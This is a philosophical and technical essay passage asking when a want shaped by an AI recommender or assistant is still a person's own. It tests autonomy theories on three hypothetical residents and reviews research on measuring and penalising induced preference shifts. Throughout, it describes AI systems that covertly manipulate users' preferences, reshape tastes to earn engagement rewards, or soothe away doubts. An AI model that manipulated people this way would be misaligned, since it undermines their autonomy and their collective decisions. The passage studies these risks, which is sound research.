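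- Maya never discussed the site. For a year, her feed showed her more and more photographs of families in parks, because she kept looking at them. She now loves parks and has half forgotten that she ever wanted anything else.
- The widower talked to the assistant every night for months. It was warm about trees and quiet, and cool about new buildings. He has taken on its outlook, knows where he got it, and is glad.

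### Wanting to have the want

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, uses the structure of a person's desires to judge whether a desire is her own. He calls the desire that actually moves someone to act her "will". A second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire should be her will. He compares three drug addicts with irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving and can sensibly claim that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, although he couldn't have stopped himself.

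As a test of ownership, this becomes:

*A want is a person's own if she wants it to be the one that moves her.*

Ruth, Maya and the widower all pass Frankfurt's test, provided they are happy to be moved by a love of parks. Frankfurt saw that manipulated people could pass too. In a footnote, he supposes that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and he concludes that the addict and that person may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. On this view, the assistant's makers might bear some responsibility, but the widower's want would still be his own.

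Frankfurt also describes a more demanding condition, freedom of the will, which requires that a person could have whichever will she wanted. He models it on freedom of action. It applies Ingham's conditional to the will, so it has the same gap. Maya could go back to acting on her old concern for cheap rents if she wanted that concern to move her, but because of her feed, she doesn't want it to.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that second-order volitions are only more desires, so they just add to the number of desires in conflict. A person could be a wanton about those as well. He looks instead at what people value, meaning the principles and ends they would defend in a cool moment, without deceiving themselves. Watson notes that some desires, and conditions such as drunkenness, affect a person's judgement only while they last. If the widower wanted the park at midnight and regretted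 it at breakfast, Watson would have grounds for saying that the want didn't reflect his values, but the widower still wants the park at breakfast.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin at first required people to identify with their desires, but "identify" is ambiguous. If it means acknowledging a desire as part of oneself, an addict can do that with a craving he loathes. If it means approving of the desire, the test excludes many traits that people recognise as their own but don't much like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin later required, among other things, that a person be able to ask whether she identifies with a desire, not that she actually identify with it. Ruth clearly can ask this, and so can Maya, though nothing prompts her to. It is less clear that the widower can, because the assistant is the one he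 would discuss it with.

### How the want arose

Suppose a gardener in the town, after forty years of growing roses, has exactly the same desires and values as Maya has now, and the same attitudes towards them. A test that considers only a person's present state must produce the same result for both, but a historical test can distinguish them because it considers how their desires and values formed.

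The best-known historical test comes from Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out its three conditions, which in simpler words are:

1. The person didn't resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance didn't result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
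3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Christman sets a low standard for minimal rationality, requiring only that a person's beliefs contain no obvious inconsistencies and that her preferences be transitive. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

Ruth passes because she watched her own mind change and saw nothing to resist. Maya wasn't paying attention, so the verdict on her depends on what she would have done if she had been. If she would have been annoyed to see an algorithm working on her tastes and scrolled past the photographs, her love of parks isn't her own. If she would have shrugged, her love of parks is her own, even though the feed did the same thing in both cases. Most verdicts about feeds will probably be hypothetical like this, because people often don't notice such changes, as in Piccardi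 and colleagues' experiment.

The widower paid attention and didn't resist, so he passes Christman's test unless grief and loneliness stopped him from reflecting. Christman wouldn't reject his want merely because he formed it in an unusual way. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants to make her choices by that process. Other philosophers require "substantive independence", which means that other people must not constrain how someone forms her desires and plans, even if she freely accepted the constraint. The widower might fail that test, and so might a novice who enters a monastery to obey. Critics object that such a requirement reserves autonomy for ways of life that the theorist approves of.

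When someone judges the process also matters. Robert Young proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning how she came to have it. Christman replied that severe enough conditioning could make her identify with the desire even then. His own later theory, which Quante (2012) examines in *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy*, requires that a person wouldn't feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on it in light of its history. This theory has a similar weakness. If someone showed Maya a year of her old feed today, she might well be grateful for it, because she would be judging the photographs by the taste they gave her. She would have been a better judge a year ago, but researchers can know what she thought then only if they asked her at the time.

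Mele points out that Christman's rationality condition applies only to past reflection. Someone could acquire a desire rationally and later lose the ability to reconsider it. According to *Beyond History*, Mele holds that full autonomy covers how a person develops an attitude, whether she keeps it, and how it affects what she does. The widower may have adopted the assistant's outlook freely in the spring, but if the assistant has soothed away every doubt he has raised since, he may no longer hold that outlook freely.

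### Whether good reasons could change it

A want might also count as someone's own if it would respond to good reasons, however it began. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea to explain when people are morally responsible for their actions. *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012) starts from the proposal that a person has "guidance control" of an action if it comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation.

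The difficulty is deciding how responsive it must be. Requiring a person to act differently whenever she has sufficient reason to would excuse everyone who is merely weak-willed. Requiring only that some reason would move her is too lenient. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets the lenient requirement but still doesn't seem responsible, because the reasons that would stop him form a strange pattern. Fischer and Ravizza therefore separate receptivity, which is recognising reasons, from reactivity, which is acting on them. They ask for a good deal of the first and only a little of the second. Adapted to wants, their condition is roughly:

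*A want is a person's own if it comes from her own way of forming wants, which recognises good reasons in an intelligible pattern and would respond to at least some of them.*

Ruth passes the test easily. She would reconsider if her older neighbours told her they would rather have their grandchildren living nearby than a bench to sit on.

Maya would vote for the flats if she learned that the soil was too contaminated for a park. But that reason is about this particular park, and even someone devoted to parks would accept it. A harder test is whether she responds to the fact that her daughter can't afford to stay in the town. A year ago that fact would have decided her vote, but now it hardly moves her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that reasons may be grounded in a person's own desires and interests, or may have an independent source. If Maya's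 reasons depend entirely on what she now desires, the feed removed the reason when it removed the desire, so she passes the test. If the reason is independent of her desires, she fails, but then someone else has decided what she ought to care about.

The widower's case would be easier to study. If he dismisses a neighbour's argument for the flats but accepts the same argument from the assistant the next night, he is responding to the assistant rather than the argument. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning who delivers the argument. They would need to choose a subject on which the assistant knew no more than the neighbour, because it is normal to defer to someone better informed.

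### Wants that fit what is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately cultivates a liking for what is within reach. The corresponding test is:

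*A want is a person's own unless it arose through an unnoticed adjustment to the options available.*

All three residents pass when it comes to the site, because the council would build either plan and they have nothing to adjust to. But the widower may have adapted to losing his wife and seeing less of his friends by coming to prefer the assistant's company, which he can still have.

Elster's test, like Pettit's argument about doors, is of little use against a persuader that leaves every option open. Colburn's explanation of what is wrong with adaptive preferences applies more widely. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites Colburn's argument that unconscious influences interfere with autonomy because the person can't correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. Maya fails this test. She would probably say she wants the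 park because she has always been an outdoor person. Ruth and the widower can both accurately explain why they want what they want. But hardly anyone can explain where their taste in music came from, so a strict version of the test would count many harmless wants as not a person's own.

| Condition for a want to be one's own | Ruth | Maya | The widower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses it (Frankfurt) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
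| Can question it (Dworkin) | Passes | Passes | Doubtful |
| Did not or would not resist its development (Christman) | Passes | Fails if she would have resisted | Fails if loneliness stopped him reflecting |
| Would respond to good reasons (Fischer and Ravizza) | Passes | Unclear until we know what counts as a reason | Fails if he follows only the assistant |
| Did not adapt it to the available options (Elster) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
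| Can understand why she has it (Colburn) | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The choice of test has practical consequences, because Maya and the widower tend to fail for different reasons. A label on Maya's feed explaining why it showed her so many parks might be enough to meet Colburn's test. The same label would not help the widower, because he already knows where his outlook came from.

### The regress objection

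Ruth's want has outside causes too. She might never have thought about her neighbours without the assistant, and her upbringing helped make her someone who is moved by loneliness. If her endorsement makes the want her own, then the endorsement must also be her own, yet it has outside causes as well. She could endorse that endorsement, but the new attitude would need endorsing in turn, and so on without end. Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination can produce those desires too. The same conversations produced both the widower's outlook and his approval of it. Christman reports that the philosopher Galen Strawson concluded from this kind of reasoning that free action is impossible.

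Frankfurt replies that the series can stop without being arbitrary. When someone commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, and no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to go any higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Neither version does much to exclude desires instilled by a persuader, because a really successful one would leave people both decisive and at ease. Requiring all of a person's desires to fit together doesn't help either, since, as Christman observes, manipulators could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, and even a coherent life.

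A better reply is that people don't need to be the ultimate source of their wants. Christman accepts that no person is self-made, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* proposes that autonomy requires only the capacity to assess one's desires critically. The regress then ends with an ability, which needs no further validation.

This answers the objection that every want has outside causes, but the ability to judge has outside causes too. School usually improves it, and a flattering adviser might make it worse. Researchers could partly test which effect the assistant has had by giving the widower good and bad arguments on subjects it has never mentioned, and checking whether he distinguishes them as well as he did before he started using it. They would still need a standard for what makes an argument good, though that is less contentious than a standard for what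 he should want.

### Control by an interested agent

Another reply to the regress is that a want that comes from outside can still be a person's own, provided nobody else with an interest in the result controls it. *Human autonomy with AI in the loop* (2025) applies a similar distinction, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's contrast between self-control and remote control, to recommender systems. By filtering information, a recommender can improve people's control over their decisions, but it can also act as a remote control that restricts them.

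The difference matters in the town because an agent can adjust when its influence isn't working. A landscape may have given Maya's grandmother a love of open space, but it couldn't have adjusted if she had moved to the city and liked it. If the widower starts to lean towards the flats, the assistant can try a different approach the next evening, so his wants depend on its aim as well as on its past influence.

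That suggests a condition which doesn't mention endorsement at all:

*A want is independent of an agent if the person would have had it whichever want that agent had aimed to produce.*

An investigator applies the test by changing the agent's aim and observing whether what the person wants changes too. This doesn't require deciding which of the person's higher-order attitudes are authentic, so it avoids the regress.

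Ruth, who passed everything in the table, might fail this test. Suppose the assistant chose to tell her about lonely neighbours because its makers earn a commission on parks. If they had earned it on flats, the assistant would have told her, just as truthfully, about young families leaving the town, and she would have gone on wanting the flats. Her preference then depends on the makers' aim, even though she reflected carefully on accurate information. If she would have preferred the park even after hearing the case for the flats, her preference is independent of that aim. An honest persuader can change what she wants only as far as true considerations would persuade her, but this protects her less when there are persuasive true considerations on both sides, as there often are in politics.

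Some philosophers deny that it makes any special difference whether another agent caused a person's actions. Derk Pereboom imagines a man called Plum whose actions result from other people's manipulation. In one version the manipulation is direct and immediate, and in another it happens only at the beginning of his life. Pereboom argues that if manipulation takes away Plum's responsibility, so do the ordinary causes that determine what everyone does. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer replies that Plum can be responsible in the second version but not in the first, where the mechanism that produces his actions isn't his own.

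This argument is about who deserves blame, so the town doesn't have to settle it. Maya may be no more responsible for a taste she inherited than for one her feed gave her. But an agent that controls the wants of enough residents controls what the council builds, and an inherited taste gives nobody that power. Like Ingham's condition for popular rule, though, a test for such control misses an accidental bias that nobody could redirect.

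### Preferences about how preferences change

Franklin and colleagues offer AI designers a criterion that covers accidents as well. They distinguish two kinds of preference that people have about their own preferences. A meta-preference concerns what to prefer, as when someone has a racist instinct and wishes she didn't. A preference-change preference concerns how her preferences form. Someone might be glad to end up loving parks and still object to getting there through subliminal messages. The cap on influence in *Constructive Alignment* is a preference of this second kind. Franklin and colleagues use the two ideas to separate permissible preference change from manipulation. Roughly:

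*A change in what someone wants is permissible if it fits her own preferences about what she wants and how that changes.*

An important advantage of this test over Christman's later one is that designers can ask users in advance what kinds of influence they accept. When Maya joined the platform, she could have told it that recommendations were fine but that it mustn't reshape her tastes without telling her. Her feed would then have broken her rule, even if no one intended it to. The widower might have set no rule, or asked for a companion that would change him, in which case his preference would pass the test.

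A recommender couldn't work out such rules from what people click on. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't infer both what someone prefers and how rational she is from her behaviour without making normative assumptions. Maya may click on park photographs because she loves parks, or because she has a weakness for photographs and wishes she didn't. Asking her directly is better, although the wording of a question can affect the answer.

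People also disagree about which of their own states of mind to trust. Many theories favour what a person would want after calm, informed reflection. Franklin and colleagues point out that this depends on a meta-preference for calm reflection, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

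Preferences about change can also change, which brings back part of the regress. After a year on the platform, Maya might happily drop her rule. If the platform accepts her new answer, it may be relying on permission that it created. If it holds her to the old one, it risks the kind of lock-in seen with Charlie's chatbot. Recording both answers would at least show that her rule changed while she was using the system, and someone other than the platform could then investigate why.

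### Four axes of manipulation

One can also examine the influencer. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, review existing definitions of manipulation and find that they draw on four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They are interested in systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it.

Researchers can look for an influence incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what. In Maya's case, the feed's choices affect her tastes, her tastes affect her clicks, and her clicks affect the reward. Because a path from the feed's choices to the reward runs through her tastes, the incentive exists even if nobody cares whether she likes parks. The idea of an interested agent can therefore extend to a training process that rewards a particular result. But it doesn't cover every accident, such as when a language model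 picks up manipulative habits by imitating its training text.

Intent is meant to identify systems that reliably act on such incentives. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand its behaviour as the result of planning for some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind. Under one formal definition, a system intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected the action to serve its objective at least as well as any of them. To check this, engineers would need to know the system's objective and how it represents the world, which they can't simply read off from a language model. They could look for adaptation instead. If the widower grew tired of hearing about trees and the assistant switched to birdsong and fresh air, with the same effect on his views, that would be some evidence of intent.

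Covertness is how unaware a person is of the way a system is trying to change her. Asking people whether a system is trying to change them is an unreliable measure, because they may not know and because the question can prompt them to say yes. Maya's feed is highly covert. The widower's assistant is partly covert, since he knows it changed him but may not know that its training rewarded the warmth that made him receptive. Even Ruth, who knew the assistant was arguing with her, might not have known why it chose those facts.

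Influence can be covert without obviously hurting anyone. When governments register people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more people end up on the register, mostly through inertia. Some would call that beneficial manipulation, while others would say that bypassing people's deliberation is itself a harm.

Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four axes into a single verdict, and they think each is hard to measure. They conclude that, without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems are learning to manipulate people. Harm is especially hard to measure because, on the definition they discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. To say whether the feed harmed Maya, an investigator has to know what her year would have been like without it. Using her old preferences as the baseline would count every change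 as harm, including changes she would have gone through anyway.

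## Measuring influence against what people would have wanted without the AI

The baseline can be what someone would want now if she had never used the AI, rather than what she used to want. The more closely her current preferences match this baseline, the more independent they are of the AI.

Let W(1) be the plan a resident wants after a year with the assistant, and W(0) the plan she would have wanted after the same year without it. If both are the park, her want is independent of the assistant, even if she began the year wanting the flats, because she would have changed her mind anyway. If W(1) is the park and W(0) is the flats, the assistant caused her to want the park. For a whole town, independence could be measured as the share of residents whose W(1) and W(0) are the same.

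Unlike Ingham's condition for popular rule, this comparison detects an accidental bias that nobody could redirect. But it counts all influence, good or bad. Ruth's preference for the park isn't independent of the assistant if she would still want the flats without it, even though she passed all the philosophical tests of whether a want is a person's own. Also, nobody can observe both W(1) and W(0) for the same resident, because each resident either used the assistant or didn't. Researchers have to estimate the missing one, or design a system that gains nothing from the difference.

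### Natural preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate W(0) for the users of a recommender such as Maya's feed. Ideally, they would like to know how her tastes would develop if she could take in everything on the platform and choose freely. Since nobody can collect that data, they use a feed that picks posts at random, and they call the changes that happen under it "natural preference shifts". The method has four steps:

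1. Collect records of what users saw and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer users' preferences from those choices and predict how the preferences will change. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.
3. Simulate users with the feed that the designers plan to release, and again with a random feed.
4. Take the posts that users chose from the planned feed. Score them by the preferences that feed gave people, then by their natural preferences, and compare.

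In symbols, the gap is

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · n_t]

Here x_t is the post chosen at step t, u_t is the user's preferences under the planned feed, and n_t is her natural preferences. Each product is how much she values the post under the corresponding preferences. If Maya scores a park photograph 9 out of 10 but would have scored it 4 with a random feed, that photograph adds 5 to the gap.

Designers can also train a recommender to keep the gap small. Carroll and colleagues scored each post by the user's current, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally. They tested this on simulated users whose preferences they knew exactly. The table compares recommenders trained to plan ahead, with and without the scores for initial and natural preferences.

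| Training | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender drove users' tastes towards one spot, where they were easier to satisfy. The other recommender got about 30% less engagement but served people far better by the standards they would otherwise have had. It did almost as well when the researchers trained it using only the learned model of users, which is all a real platform would have.

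The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated the ordinary recommender's score, measured against natural preferences, at 2.05, but the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly. The researchers also designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would benefit a recommender, and they acknowledge that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

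The gap can miss some of the feed's influence because it depends only on posts that people chose. Suppose Maya's feed makes her stop caring about rents but shows her nothing about housing. If she would have liked the park photographs just as much with a random feed, the gap is zero, even though the feed may have changed her vote.

### Removing the reward for changing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to take away the incentive to change people, without penalising the change itself. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want for it and deliberate influence could easily cause harm. Political beliefs are one of their examples. A path-specific objective rewards a system for all the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part. The score for an action a is

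U(a, Z(ā))

Here ā is a default action, Z(ā) is how the delicate part would have developed after that default, and U is the total reward. Maya's feed would get credit for the clicks that a photograph would earn if her tastes had developed as they would under the default, but not for extra clicks that the feed earned by changing her tastes.

In their simplest test, a simulated agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person stayed in the way, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

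A feed built this way would similarly adapt if Maya came to love parks after a holiday. But it would also adapt if the feed itself had accidentally caused the change. It would have no incentive to produce self-ratifying control, but it could still produce it.

Designers have to decide what would have happened by default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. Designers can simulate a policy they trust, such as random recommendations, use a rule for how tastes usually develop, or assume that tastes stay as they are. The last method is the simplest, but it works only if tastes would have changed little. Experiments alone can't establish what would have happened beyond a single step, because researchers would need to observe Maya in a world that the feed had affected in every way except through her tastes, but over time her tastes affect everything else she does.

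The team tested all three methods in the simulated news feed that Krueger and colleagues had used. Each slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time, but none stopped it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a random feed changed their interests. An accurate feed changed them faster because it showed the same topics more often.

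Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if people's preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. The researchers suggest that political views may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. They add that this stability could fail if the posts that best suit someone's current outlook would also happen to radicalise them.

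### Scoring a system by people's original opinions

A designer could instead model a user's initial opinions, freeze that model, and choose posts that the user would have clicked on with those opinions. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as assuming that the user's tastes stay the same. As with initial reward, changing the user's opinions does not in itself benefit the system.

They also report an objection from the researchers Armstrong and Gorman. The system may still influence opinions systematically if people's opinions and the system's score share information, meaning that knowing one helps to predict the other. Suppose the assistant can talk to a resident about trees or bus routes. By her original opinions, she would rate the conversation about trees 8 out of 10 and the one about buses 6. Talking about trees also makes her fonder of parks. An assistant scored by her original opinions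 will always talk about trees, and she will end up wanting the park, just as she would if the assistant had set out to persuade her.

Penalising the gap from natural preferences wouldn't prevent this either. The conversation about trees scores well by her original, natural and current preferences, so there may be no gap to penalise. To prevent it, the designer would have to directly measure how much her wants change, not just how well the assistant serves her earlier ones.

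The frozen model also has to be built from data about Maya. A platform gets such data mainly by showing people things, so its earliest reliable record of her tastes may already reflect its own influence.

### Eight objectives compared

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing an AI with an "inaction policy", under which it always does nothing. The AI influences a person if

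P(θ_0, ..., θ_H−1 | π) ≠ P(θ_0, ..., θ_H−1 | π_noop)

where θ is the person's cognitive state at each step, π is how the AI behaves and π_noop is inaction. Unlike Farquhar and colleagues' method, this definition counts side effects as well as influence that the system gains from.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" uses the Dynamic Reward MDP to compare eight objectives for an AI whose user's preferences can change. The table applies each objective to three users. Bob starts in his original state and could become a conspiracy theorist. Derek starts out ambitious and could become an unhappy poet. Diana starts out tired, and the AI could nudge her into exercising.

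| Objective | Whose standards count | Influence it can reward | Where doing nothing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Making people easier to satisfy | Derek |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Anything the final self approves of | None of the three |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locking people in, or serving an ambition they come to regret | Bob, Diana |
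| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Serving those standards even if the actual person now objects | Bob, Diana |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | None | Bob, Derek, Diana |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait | Bob, Diana |
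| Privileged reward | Those of one version the designer picks | Whatever that version approves of | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | Only influence that no version would rank below inaction | Bob, Derek, Diana |

Natural shifts reward comes closest to turning the comparison with W(0) into a goal for a system. It protects Bob, but it works as badly as initial reward for Derek, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI. So even an accurate baseline can justify influence that the person ends up resenting.

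ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, first rules out any behaviour that some version of the person would consider worse than inaction, so every version has a veto, including the tired Diana. From what remains, it picks behaviour that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. ParetoUD recommends acting in only one of the paper's five examples, which involves a man who drinks less water than he means to. The AI makes him anxious about dehydration, so he aims too high and ends up drinking the amount he originally wanted. No version of him would rank this below inaction, though many people would hesitate to call it respectful.

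### What "without the AI" means

It isn't obvious what counts as inaction for a chatbot. If a resident asks what else could go on the site and the assistant refuses to answer, she may never think of combining a park with flats, in which case the refusal has influenced what she wants. Refusing could also leave her knowing less than if the assistant had never existed, because she now relies on it and might otherwise have asked an architect or gone to a public meeting. Carroll and colleagues admit that it is difficult to say what counts as inaction in practice. In their clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

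There may also be no AI-free world left to compare with. A resident without one company's AI assistant would probably use another's. Suppose both assistants favour parks, and either alone would persuade her. Removing just one would not change what she wants, so her preference would seem independent of each, even though it depends on having at least one. An inspector could detect this dependence only by comparing her with someone who used neither.

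What people would have wanted without the AI isn't necessarily a good standard. If a property developer had covered the town in leaflets with false figures about rents, residents without the assistant would have believed them. An assistant that corrected the figures would then score worse for influence than one that kept quiet. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough when people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction.

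Holding people to the baseline would also stop them from learning anything they wouldn't have learned alone. Ruth would never have heard about her neighbours. As Carroll and colleagues point out, influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. So a departure from the baseline is worth investigating, but shouldn't be treated as harmful by definition. Carroll and colleagues take this approach in their 2022 method, trusting certain shifts and flagging the rest, knowing that some of the flagged shifts will be harmless.

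### A hold-out group in the town

The town could estimate W(0) without a simulator by withholding the assistant from randomly chosen residents. Suppose 2,000 people sign up. The makers give the assistant to 1,000 of them and ask the others, the hold-out group, to wait until after the vote. Because the groups are chosen at random, they should be alike, on average, in everything except access to the assistant.

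If 58% of the users and 50% of the hold-out group then want the park, the estimated effect is 8 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4 to 12 points. If the makers also asked everyone's opinion at the start, the hold-out group would show how many people change their minds in a year without the AI.

The trial can't show whether any particular resident would have wanted the same thing without the assistant. An 8-point difference could mean that the assistant persuaded 8% of people to favor the park and changed nobody else's mind, or that it persuaded 28% to favor the park and 20% to stop favoring it. Based on the final percentages alone, the share of people whose preference depends on the assistant could be anywhere between 8% and 92%. Asking people how they reached their view might narrow this range, but people often don't notice influence or can't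 explain it.

A third group could use an assistant trained differently, for example without residents' ratings. Comparing the two groups that use an assistant would show how much of the effect came from that training rather than from having an assistant. This would be useful even if nobody could be kept away from AI altogether.

Once residents talk to each other, the assistant influences the hold-out group too. Suppose only 45% of people would have wanted the park if nobody in town had used the assistant. Support among users rises to 58%, and they tell their neighbours about the trees, so support in the hold-out group rises to 50%. The measured effect is still 8 points, but the assistant has moved its users by 13 points and everyone else by 5. If people talked so much that support reached 58% in both groups, the measured effect would be zero just when the influence was greatest. The trial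 can also overstate the effect, if residents in the hold-out group get tired of hearing about trees and turn against the park.

Randomised studies of social media have the same weakness. *Constructive Alignment* cites one from before the 2018 US election, in which losing access to Facebook reduced people's news consumption and political polarisation and improved their reported wellbeing. But the people who left could still talk to friends who had stayed.

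Researchers could deal with some of this by randomising whole towns. That would take many towns, because neighbours who influence each other don't count as separate pieces of evidence. It would also miss any influence that travelled between towns, for instance through national news.

### Limits on how preferences change over time

*Constructive Alignment* treats influence as something to govern continuously, not a fault to remove. It would let a system pursue people's wellbeing only in ways that meet five constraints. Bounded influence, the cap on how far a system may move someone, is the one that depends on a baseline:

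Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π0[θ_t])

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

Here θ_t is the person's preferences at time t, π is the system's actual policy, and π0 is the baseline policy. The distance between the average preferences expected under each policy is measured by d, and δ and B are the limits. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For a tutoring system, it could be what a pupil would come to want with a human tutor, which avoids treating all learning as a problem.

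The formula doesn't quite work as intended. The paper describes δ as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the person's total distance from the baseline at that moment, so a system could move someone to the limit in one step. The sum also gives more weight to early influence. If the assistant moves a resident 4 points from the baseline in the first of ten weeks and she stays there, it uses 40 points of the budget, while the same change in the last week uses only 4. The formula also compares averages, so it could show no influence from an assistant that was equally likely to make her love parks or hate them.

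The other four constraints cover some of what distance alone misses. A system shouldn't set people's short-term wants against their deeper values, or make them more mistaken about the facts behind their preferences. Afterwards, people should endorse what happened, judging by the preferences they have then. When a system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open. The paper leaves the limits, the distance measure and the baseline for others to choose, and suggests stricter requirements for systems with more influence.

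A cap on how far the assistant may shift each person's preference can still leave it with great power over a vote. Suppose residents rate their preference from 0 (the flats) to 100 (the park) and vote for the park if their rating is above 50, and the cap is 5 points. If 10% of residents are between 46 and 50, the assistant can turn a 55–45 win for the flats into a 55–45 win for the park without exceeding the cap for anyone.

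## Independent preferences in a whole society

Limiting how much an AI system can change what each person wants doesn't always protect the public. Conversely, a public might have independent wants even if few of its members do. Ingham's condition for popular rule allows for this, because it requires that no agent or group control the people's collective will about policy, but not that each citizen's opinions be free from control.

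Ingham supposes, for the sake of argument, that the leaders of each party control the opinions of most of their own supporters. If the leaders want different things, their efforts could cancel out, and nobody would control what the public as a whole wants.

### When rival persuaders cancel out

Suppose two companies offer assistants, A and B, in the town, and each assistant can decide how a different 40 of the 100 voters vote. The other 20 use neither assistant, and 15 of them prefer the park while 5 prefer the flats.

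| A pushes | B pushes | Votes for the park | Votes for the flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Flats | 55 | 45 |
| Flats | Park | 55 | 45 |
| Park | Park | 95 | 5 |
| Flats | Flats | 15 | 85 |

When the assistants push in opposite directions, the park wins no matter which of them supports it. The 20 remaining voters decide the result, even though the assistants control what 80% of the town wants.

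This works only if each assistant opposes the other. If B pushed the flats whatever A did, A could get a majority for the park by pushing the park, or for the flats by pushing the flats. A would then control the public's will, even though B has just as many users.

Ingham expects that if a policy lacks independent popular support, some political party will see a chance to win votes by opposing it. If the existing parties don't take that chance and new ones can't enter, he says, the system isn't competitive. He concludes that in a competitive democracy, political elites as a class can't control the popular will, any more than producers as a group can set the price in a competitive market.

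AI companies compete for users rather than votes, so the company behind B gains nothing by arguing for the flats just because A favours the park. Ingham's argument also works only if the persuaders didn't create everyone's opinions, since otherwise an opposing party would have nobody to appeal to. In the table, the 20 voters who use neither assistant hold these independent opinions. If everyone used one assistant or the other, and the two pushed in opposite directions, the result would be a tie or a win for whichever company had more customers.

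Competition also doesn't cancel out aims the competitors share. Cigarette companies compete for smokers, but they all gain when more people smoke. Similarly, every AI company gains if people want to use AI more. In the four-week companion trial, warmer models increased people's desire for AI companionship, and a rival company would have little reason to undo that.

### How many persuaders there are, and who can change them

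The number of AI products overstates the number of separate sources of persuasion, because a homework helper and a bank's chatbot may run on the same model. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. The seven include a chip maker and a car maker, so the list is a better guide to who pays for AI than to whose assistants people talk to. For the vote, the companies' shares of users matter more than the number of companies, because an assistant that could decide the votes of 51 residents would control the result even if it had twenty rivals.

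Owners and governments can change a model's answers. Jedlička mentions that Elon Musk and his company xAI have described their chatbot, Grok, as "anti-woke", and that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests, which fits China's rules on AI content. He also suggests that early decisions about training data and rules of behaviour can leave lasting traces in later models. Some developers publish their models for anyone to run and modify. More people could then use these models to persuade others, but the modified versions may keep some of the original's leanings.

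These differences between models support Ingham's argument, because persuaders who disagree are less likely to act as one group. But a government that could instruct every company would be a single controller, no matter how many assistants people could choose from.

### Assistants that lean the same way

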